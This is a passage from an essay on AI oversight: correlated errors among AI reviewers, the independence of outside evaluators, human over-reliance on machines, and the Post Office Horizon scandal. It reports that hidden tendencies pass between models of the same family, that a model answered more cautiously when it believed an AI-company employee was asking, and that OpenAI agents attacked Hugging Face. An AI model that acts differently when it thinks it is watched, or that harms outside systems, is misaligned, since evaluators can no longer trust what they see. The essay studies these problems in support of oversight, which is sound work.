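Language models can pass on hidden tendencies in a comparable way. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained another copy of the original model on those numbers, it came to prefer owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect did not appear when the two models came from different base models. A reviewer from the same model family as a company's coding agent may therefore share the agent's hidden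 tendencies.

### How much a second judge adds

Two compilers can be compared bit by bit, but two reviewers of a login page have only their verdicts to compare. Suppose each of them misses 10 per cent of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same fault 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If the second misses 60 per cent of the faults that got past the first, both will miss 6 per cent (0.1 × 0.6). For 10,000 changes, of which 500 are faulty, the results would be:

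| Reviewers | Faulty changes that get through |
|---|---|
| One | 50 |
| Two with independent misses | 5 |
| Two, where the second misses 60% of what the first missed | 30 |

If each fault costs 100, the second reviewer saves 0.45 per change when the misses are independent and only 0.20 when they overlap. A company that looked only at each reviewer's own miss rate could not tell these cases apart, and might choose the wrong reviewer. A second reviewer who misses 30 per cent of faults, independently of the first, would let 15 faulty changes through. That is half as many as one who misses only 10 per cent but tends to miss the same faults as the first.

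Agreement between reviewers can also mislead. The two whose misses overlap would give the same verdict on 92 per cent of faulty changes, but even independent reviewers would agree on 82 per cent, because both are usually right (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). One way to correct for this is to ask what share of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

(0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

A score of 0 means that reviewers agree no more than independent reviewers would, and 1 means that they always agree. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel, Joschka Strüber and colleagues use a more elaborate measure of this kind, which also accounts for the probability that a language model gives to each possible answer. They found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to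 models whose mistakes were similar to their own. A company can avoid having a model review its own work by choosing another model, but that alone would not solve this problem.

Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 language models for *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four options, models that picked at random among the three wrong ones would agree about 33 per cent of the time. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, which would raise the figure even for unrelated models. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and used different designs.

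Kim and colleagues' 60 per cent is how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong, which is different from the 60 per cent in the table. A company choosing a reviewer needs to know how often the second model is wrong when the first is. The finding still matters because two judges that make the same mistake will appear to confirm each other, whereas if they made different mistakes, their disagreement would at least alert someone to check.

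Models also give similar answers to questions without a right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang, Yuanjun Chai and colleagues asked 25 models, many times each, to write a metaphor about time. Most of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver. This suggests that buying from several companies gives customers less variety than they might expect, though it does not measure errors.

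People who work separately can also make the same mistakes, because some parts of a problem are harder than others. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 versions of one program, which students at two universities had written separately. They ran a million tests and found that several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An engineer is still likely to differ from a language model more than a second language model does, since she did not learn from the same text by the same method. The company would have to measure how much she differs on a particular kind of fault.

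A company can plant known faults, give them all to the first reviewer, and count how many of the missed faults the second reviewer catches. The test needs many faults, because if the company plants 200 and the first reviewer misses 10 per cent, only 20 remain to test the second. The result also applies only to the types of fault that somebody thought to plant. If the agent and both reviewers read "keep customers logged in" as permission for a month-long session, none of them will flag the change. An engineer can catch this by asking the person who made the request what they meant.

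### Why nobody should judge their own cause

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason for using outside evaluators. An outsider with different blind spots can help even if everyone involved is honest. But a competent reviewer may also have a reason to approve bad work, and more competence does not solve that problem.

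Lawyers have an old rule that nobody should be a judge in their own cause. In Dr Bonham's Case (1610), the London College of Physicians had fined and imprisoned Thomas Bonham for practising without its licence. The judge Edward Coke objected that the College was acting as both judge and party, since it kept half of such fines. In 1852 the House of Lords set aside a decision the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, had made in favour of a canal company in which he owned shares, even though nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him.

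The rule applies even to honest judges because a biased judge and an impartial one can write the same judgment, so an outsider cannot tell from the decisions which judges are dishonest. Asking who owns shares is easier than finding out what a judge was thinking.

In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argues against applying the rule everywhere. He points out that governments often let institutions judge their own cause, as when legislators set their own pay, and that impartiality has to be weighed against other considerations such as expertise. AI developers have a strong claim to expertise, since they know their models better than any outsider. That is a good reason to have them test their models, but it does not show that their word should settle whether to release a model on which their income depends.

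An outside review can find problems that a developer's own assessment misses. In 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, and METR, the nonprofit that evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed the part about automated research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, question framing and other problems. The conclusion could still be true, but readers would have had more difficulty discovering how weak the support was if Anthropic had not shared non-public material with METR.

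An outside evaluator can acquire a stake too, most obviously by taking the developer's money. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts before the company collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Andersen had earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for other services, so it had a lot to lose by upsetting its client.

The best evidence that payment matters comes from an experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories there hired and paid their own environmental auditors, who reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Independent measurements put the figure at 59 per cent. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed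 fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The researchers made all these changes together, so the experiment does not show how much each one contributed. It also concerned a quantity that a second team could measure, whereas two AI evaluators may honestly disagree about a model's motives. Still, it supports the proposal in Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* that leading AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would start. An evaluator would then not depend on the single company it assessed, but it might still hesitate to upset the industry as a whole.

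### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators could do very little. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that this work should not be considered an audit of either model. METR lacked the access for a proper evaluation and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

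In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that these evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and a right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised that his company would do the same. Later that month several companies signed a one-page accord with the US government that also included independent evaluation. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the accord did not specify how such reviews should work.

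Embedding evaluators in a company helps with access but may give them a new kind of stake, even if nobody pays or threatens them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. He also fears that auditors who get a desk and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

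The model may also react to the evaluator. Researchers at Transluce gave a model the same tasks but changed who it believed it was talking to. The differences were small on average, but the model tended to answer more cautiously when it believed the user worked for an AI company. An evaluator using an employee's account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than a customer would. This is a practical reason to vary who appears to be asking, in addition to the general problem that models can recognise tests.

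Evaluators and companies have disagreed most about publication. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the discussions, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October over evaluators' reports. One person said talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek the right to approve the full text and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

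Control over publication matters even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose again that people think it 10 per cent likely that a model has a serious flaw, and that an evaluator finds such flaws 60 per cent of the time without false alarms. If the company hires one evaluator and must publish the report, a clean result lowers the probability to about 4 per cent. Now suppose the company hires three evaluators, whose misses are independent, and can choose which report to publish. If the model is flawed, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one will miss the flaw (1 − 0.6³). A reader who sees one clean report, and knows nothing about the others, should still think a flaw about 8 per cent likely.

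A company can also influence a report through the evidence it supplies. METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Reuters reports that the investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps in the data. They caught the omission because they could look for it and return to OpenAI.

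OpenAI signed its first agreements for embedded evaluation on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of access to model checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with staff. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms give them much less access than employees have. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only some staff may talk to them. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, less than METR had proposed. None of the projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

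The terms for Apollo show both the freedom an evaluator can get and the limits on that freedom. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so, and readers would at least know that something was missing.

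### A standard for independence and its critics

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) is an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, with signatories such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It calls for evaluators that no AI company owns or governs, that have no other significant business with the companies, and whose pay does not depend on their findings. It also calls for several organisations to examine each company, with freedom to report where they disagree and access equal to that of highly privileged employees. Under the letter's conditions, companies should not be able to retaliate against an evaluator for an unflattering result, and the evaluator's funding should continue after one.

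*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the Forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, clause by clause. One of the standard's questions is whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last month or is about to join it can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

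Bak-Coleman reports that one contributor to a METR assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment. But Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist required. That counts in METR's favour, though disclosure did not remove the contributor's stake. Lord Cottenham's decision would still not have stood if he had merely disclosed his shares. Bak-Coleman describes a stricter rule at two American heart associations, where panel members with relevant interests may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

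AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but Bak-Coleman notes that it does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI, received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. Nothing public shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require disclosure of the stake if Anthropic still holds it. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. He thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI resembles contract work, since the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

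In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman complains more broadly that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, that those charities fund evaluators, and that staff move between all of them. Readers would be suspicious, Bak-Coleman suggests, if a charity funded by oil investors paid the people who inspected oil companies. Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after learning every detail of the conflicts of interest.

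METR says on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. But it does use large amounts of free access to the companies' models, which it would otherwise have to pay for. Its critical review of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence that these ties do not stop it from publishing unwelcome findings.

Evaluators' ties can bias them in different directions. Someone hoping for a job at Anthropic has a reason to write a favorable report, while a charity founded to prevent AI disasters may prefer evaluators who find danger. We can't tell from a list of connections which influence is stronger, but the list does give the public a reason to want several evaluators with different backers, just as a company should want reviewers who make different mistakes.

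The hardest pressure to remove is an evaluator's need to be invited back. METR and Redwood stand by their findings on the Hugging Face attack, but they acknowledged that the risk of deterring companies from calling in outsiders after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The researchers in Gujarat avoided this problem by assigning the auditors themselves, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own.

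## When to defer to a machine, and what happens when people do

A developer may have excellent evidence, from tests and from independent reviewers, that a coding agent judges code better than she does. She can still read forty lines of code, think she sees a fault, and find that the agent disagrees. She then has to decide how much weight to give her own opinion.

### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

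The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that if a person has good reason to think an authority is more likely than she is to get a question right, the authority's judgement should replace her own reasons for and against the answer. Zagzebski adapted this idea, called pre-emption, from Joseph Raz's account of legal authority. For example, two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator have agreed to accept the ruling, so they misunderstand the arrangement if they then weigh it against their own views of who was right.

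Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, examines whether the same holds for AI. The main argument in favour is the track-record argument:

1. An AI system is right more often than its user about questions of a certain kind.
2. If she always adopts its answer, she will be right as often as it is.
3. If she sometimes follows her own reasons instead, she will be right less often.
4. So if she wants to be right as often as possible, she should adopt its answer and give her own reasons no weight.

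On the rival view, which philosophers call the total evidence view, the user adds the system's answer to the reasons she already has. The answer may be a very strong reason, but it doesn't cancel the others. Lange defends a version of this view and reviews three objections to pre-emption. First, an authority may have overlooked something the user knows. Second, a person who has given up all her own reasons to defer to a bad authority has none left to help her notice that it is bad. Third, a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis has a verdict but doesn't understand the case.

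Lange thinks AI makes each of these worse. Users of a system with an impressive record may assume that it has already accounted for whatever they know, and the system shows fewer of the signs, such as hesitation, that lead people to question a human expert.

A defender of pre-emption can fairly reply that the doctor who sets aside her reasons for deciding differently still remembers them, and can return to them if the system's record gets worse. But the defender then accepts that her reasons are useful for deciding when to stop deferring, and the arithmetic of disagreement shows that they are useful for more than that.

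### What a disagreement is worth

Suppose the question is whether a code change is safe, and that half of all changes are. The machine is right 90 per cent of the time and the developer 80 per cent, about safe and unsafe changes alike, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 changes, the results would be:

| | Developer right | Developer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 720 | 180 |
| Machine wrong | 80 | 20 |

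The developer and the machine disagree about 260 changes, and the machine is right about 180 of those, or 69 per cent. If the developer always follows the machine, she is right 900 times. If she overrides it at random in half of their disagreements, she is right about the 720 changes they both judged correctly and 130 of the other 260. That makes 850, so her accuracy drops from 90 to 85 per cent. If she always follows her own judgement, it drops to 80. This is what we would expect from the third step of the argument.

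But the argument only concerns which answer to choose, and the developer also needs to know how sure to be. When she and the machine agree, they are right 97 per cent of the time (720 out of 740), but when they disagree, the machine is right only 69 per cent of the time. If she replaced her judgement with the machine's, she would be 90 per cent sure in both cases.

The difference can change what she should do. Suppose merging a sound change gains 10 and merging a faulty one loses 50, so merging is worthwhile only if the change is more than 83 per cent likely to be sound. The machine calls a change safe and the developer disagrees. If she ignores her own view, she will merge it, expecting to gain 4 on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50). But changes of this kind are sound only 69 per cent of the time, so she will lose about 8.5 on average. She should leave the change out even though the machine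 is probably right about it.

Several weaker judges can also outweigh a stronger one. If a second engineer, equally accurate and independent of the first, also thinks the change is unsafe, the probability that the machine is right falls to 36 per cent. It would fall less if the two engineers tended to make the same mistakes.

For estimates of quantities, the third step is often false. Suppose the machine's estimates of how long a job will take have a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 hours and the developer's have a typical error of 15. If neither tends to guess too high or too low and their errors are independent, the plain average of the two estimates has a typical error of 9 hours. The average is more accurate than the machine's estimate alone because some of the errors cancel out. The argument works better for yes-or-no questions because a yes and a no can't be averaged.

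Even on those, the developer can beat the machine if she can recognise its typical errors. Perhaps she has learned that it goes wrong when a request is ambiguous, so she overrides it mainly in those cases. Say this leads her to override 60 of the 80 wrong answers she disagrees with, and 18 of the 180 right ones. She is then right 942 times in 1,000 (900 + 60 − 18), more often than either of them alone. With perfect recognition she would be right 980 times, since she and the machine are both wrong about the other 20.

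The general condition is easy to state. If she overrides a share r of the wrong answers she disagrees with and a share w of the right ones, the number she gets right is:

900 + 80r − 180w

Her overrides therefore help only if she is more than 2.25 times (180/80) as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. To do that, she has to know where the machine fails, even if she is no better than it at judging code.

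Most people who work with a better machine seem to do worse than the machine would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to lose accuracy where the AI was better alone and gain it where the people were.

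### Lange's conditions in a layperson's hands

Lange tries to say when a user should override. The rule is to defer to a system that has an established advantage over the user, but to withhold or reconsider that deference if:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
- evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making errors;
- a comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees;
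- the user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

This is closer to Zagzebski's view than the label "total evidence" suggests. If none of the four conditions holds, the user adopts the answer. The conditions also don't cover everything in the arithmetic. For example, they allow for disagreement from a comparably reliable authority, but under the arithmetic, disagreement from two less reliable engineers can be enough.

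A radiologist could apply the rule because she knows which scans the software was tested on, sees many of its mistakes, and can ask a colleague. A patient who asks a chatbot whether she can take a common painkiller with her blood-pressure tablets would find it much harder. The chatbot will answer as fluently about medicines as about anything else, so she can't tell where its validated domain ends. She sees only her own conversations, and if an answer harms her she may never connect the two. A second chatbot may repeat the first one's error. She knows things the chatbot doesn't, such as that she has kidney trouble, but she will mention this only if she realises it matters.

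If the rule's four conditions refer to what the user has noticed, the less she knows, the more she should defer, because she will notice fewer problems. If they refer to the actual facts, she can't tell whether they are met.

Lange's best answer is that the rule applies only to systems that have demonstrated their reliability, which Lange thinks few current systems have done. Some narrow medical-imaging tools come close, since they have been clinically validated and doctors can second-guess them. By that standard, the patient has no obligation to defer to her chatbot by default. She can't validate it herself, but she can ask whether a regulator or hospital has. Until one has, she has better reason to defer to her pharmacist.

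People often decide whether to defer to a machine on grounds unrelated to its reliability. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a displayed chain of thought makes a model look like something that could have sound judgement, and that people then defer to it if they also believe it is cleverer than they are. The paper cites evidence that an explanation can increase trust even when its content is random, and that fewer than 1 per cent of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to the source.

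Reading the research might not help the patient either. According to Lack and colleagues, a systematic review found that only a tiny fraction of the studies claiming that AI outperforms clinicians had a design that could show it.

Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, surveyed 610 people, initially recruited among computer science students in Milan. Those with more general trust in automation were more willing to defer to AI, particularly in matters such as criminal justice and job-matching. This is only a correlation, and what people say about hypothetical judges may differ from what they do when given an actual answer.

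### Warning lights and mammograms

Psychologists were studying automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it, long before chatbots. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flying task that included watching gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced when something needed attention. The researchers told them that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

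When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who faced the same events without an aid. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges showed was wrong, students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases. The two errors need different remedies, because a person can question a bad instruction but has nothing to prompt her when the aid is silent.

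The students were novices, but experts show the bias too. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and score them on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. Before scoring each one, the radiologists saw a score that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten of these scores were right, but the researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

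| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong, but almost none when it was right. A hospital that tested such a system only on cases it handled well might conclude that junior staff could use it as safely as senior staff.

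### Cognitive surrender

A chatbot can answer almost any question and give reasons for its answer, so it gives people more to defer to than a warning light does. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested people on seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

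In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short explanation.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
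| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 80 per cent of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised their average confidence from 65 to 77 on a scale of 0 to 100, although about half of its answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call it cognitive surrender when people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny and treat it as their own. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person gives part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking about the whole.

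The first experiment doesn't prove that people had stopped thinking. They probably expected a chatbot to be good at puzzles, and the researchers had secretly made it bad at them. If it had been right 95 per cent of the time, people who behaved the same way would have got about 69 per cent of the puzzles right, compared with 46 per cent on their own. Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time raised average accuracy slightly, to about 51 per cent.

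The third experiment's results are harder to dismiss because 238 of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot, compared with 20 per cent among people without pay or feedback, but they still followed most of them. They solved 46 per cent of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, and 64 per cent when they had to work without it. They had only a few puzzles to learn how unreliable it was, and longer experience might have made them warier.

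In the second experiment, some participants were under time pressure, with 30 seconds for each puzzle. Those who consulted the chatbot at least twice solved 71 per cent of the puzzles when it was right and 12 per cent when it was wrong. They had chosen to use it, so comparisons with people who avoided it may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups. But in all the experiments the researchers decided at random when the chatbot would be wrong, so its errors did cause people to make mistakes.

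People who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to do so.

### When people trust algorithms too little

Other experiments have found that people can trust algorithms too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people make forecasts, such as how well students would do on a business course given their applications. A statistical model made the same forecasts more accurately. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's, often their own. Those who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the person. They had also seen it make mistakes, which they forgave less readily than a person's.

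In a later study, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Such adjustments may reduce accuracy somewhat, but much less than rejecting the model altogether would.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found no general aversion to algorithms in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). People moved their estimates further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement. Professionals with forecasting experience relied less on the algorithm than laypeople did, which made their estimates less accurate.

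These findings are reasonably consistent. People tend to underuse an algorithm when they have seen it fail or when they have a confident opinion of their own. They tend to defer too much when the machine's errors are hard to see or when it supplies an answer they would otherwise have to work out. The developer may do both, refusing to let the agent change the login page because it once broke something there, but accepting its work on a database she has never looked at.

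Radiologists have also relied on AI both too much and too little. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2023 that radiologists gave an AI system's predictions about X-rays too little weight compared with their own judgement. Seeing the predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, although the system was more accurate than most of them. This result may differ from that of Dratsch's mammography study partly because Agarwal's radiologists saw probabilities, which they had to turn into a decision, while Dratsch's saw a rating they could simply repeat.

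Feedback does not always make people avoid a system altogether. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, the people who learned about each error rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers and followed slightly more of its right ones (92 per cent, against 88 per cent without pay or feedback). A person can see that an answer to a puzzle fails by working through it, but someone who has seen a model misjudge one student has no such way to tell which others it will misjudge, so she can only trust it less for every student.

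### Losing the skill to disagree

To recognise a machine's errors, a person has to keep the skill it is taking over. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They looked only at colonoscopies the doctors did without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced the AI and in 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards.

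This was an observational study, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. The doctors may also have been less attentive rather than less skilled. In either case, more patients who had a colonoscopy without AI might have gone home with an undetected adenoma.

An experiment on learning supports the same worry. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without help. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed this harm.

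Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a similar test in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) on 52 software engineers who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a quiz about it afterwards, and those who wrote the code by hand scored 67 per cent. These two experiments concern people who never fully learned a skill, whereas the Polish doctors had already done thousands of procedures.

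When people lose skill, deferring to the machine becomes more rational, which can lead them to lose more. If the developer's accuracy falls from 80 to 60 per cent while the machine's stays at 90, the machine will be right in 86 per cent of their disagreements instead of 69. She now has better reason to follow it every time, but she can catch at most 60 of every 100 errors it makes, down from 80. If she always defers, her overall accuracy stays at 90 per cent, so anyone who looks only at that figure will miss the change.

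Lange argues that the total evidence view protects expertise, because users who have to look for reasons not to defer stay mentally engaged. The colonoscopy results cast some doubt on this, since those doctors seem to have got worse even though they still performed the whole procedure and made the decisions. Watching for a machine's mistakes may not exercise the same ability as doing the task.

More direct measures include having a radiologist record her own verdict before she sees the software's, and having a developer write some changes herself. These measures also give them the record of disagreements they need to learn where the machine goes wrong.

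### How English law came to presume that Horizon worked

Unlike the people in these experiments, the subpostmasters who run local Post Office branches in Britain often could not override the machine. From 1999 the Post Office required them to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system maintained by Fujitsu. If Horizon showed more money than was in the till, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible for the difference.

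Horizon had faults that could create such differences. In 2015 the subpostmaster in the Scottish village of Dalmellington was recording a transfer of £8,000 when the screen froze. Each further key press recorded the transfer again, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. A fault in 2010, which affected about 60 branches, could make a branch's accounts appear to balance on the subpostmaster's screen while the Post Office's central records showed a loss or a gain. Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing.

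Staff at the Post Office and Fujitsu discussed the 2010 fault shortly before Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, went on trial that October, but nobody told her lawyers about it. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, had blamed Horizon for a shortfall of about £25,000, and the Post Office sued him. He could not afford a lawyer. In 2007 the judge decided that Horizon had been working properly, and the legal costs bankrupted Castleton.

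Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) reports more than 900 wrongful prosecutions. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015.

In England, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once barred a statement in a computer-produced document unless someone first showed that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997, and Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office supported the change. After the repeal took effect in 2000, courts could presume that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence that it had not. The barrister Paul Marshall argues that the Commission wrongly assumed that most computer errors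 are obvious to the user and that most come from what the user typed in. The 2010 fault was not obvious to the user and did not come from what the user typed in.

The presumption is a form of deference, and it would be a poor guide even if Horizon had been very reliable. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the software creates a false shortfall in only one of every 10,000 accounts, or 12 a year. If dishonest subpostmasters cause another 12, half of the people the Post Office accuses are innocent, although the software gets 99.99 per cent of accounts right. These figures are invented, but the problem is general, because the court sees only the accounts that went wrong, and a computer error is far more likely in those than in accounts overall.

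Lawyers disagree about how much the presumption contributed. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its writer knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. It had a less direct effect, leaving defendants to show that Horizon was faulty when only the Post Office and Fujitsu had the evidence. According to Legal Cheek, the Ministry of Justice has cautioned that a new rule would not stop a prosecutor from deliberately hiding evidence, as happened here. That is true, but the Post Office could not have won merely by keeping quiet about the faults if it had been required to show that Horizon worked.

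In 2019, after more than 500 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, a High Court judge found that Horizon had contained many bugs and that its original version was not remotely robust. Courts then began to overturn convictions, and in 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed most of the rest. By the end of April 2026, the government had paid more than £940 million to over 11,000 claimants under one of its compensation schemes, according to the Department for Business & Trade's *Fixed sum appeals and Shortfall Evidence processes to launch for postmasters*.

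The presumption has outlasted the convictions. In *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (January 2025), the Ministry of Justice invited views on changing it. On 10 March 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have abolished it (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Courts could then have accepted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. The amendment would not have restored section 69's requirement that prosecutors prove every computer worked, but a defendant with a reasonable challenge could have made them prove it.

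Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters for years, told the Lords that the minister seemed determined to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure instead. He also quoted a letter in which the minister described stricter practice abroad, such as in Germany, where a system has to meet formal test protocols before anyone can rely on its output. Baroness Chakrabarti, who had proposed the amendment, withdrew it. Arbuthnot called the presumption an absurdity, but it remained in force as of that debate.

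According to Hansard, Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how someone could contest a computer's error without proper access to the system that made it. Access would have helped Misra and Castleton greatly, because engineers could trace Horizon's faults in its code and records. A defendant facing evidence from a language model might get full access to the model and still be unable to find out why it was wrong.

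## Letting AI decide how far AI is trusted

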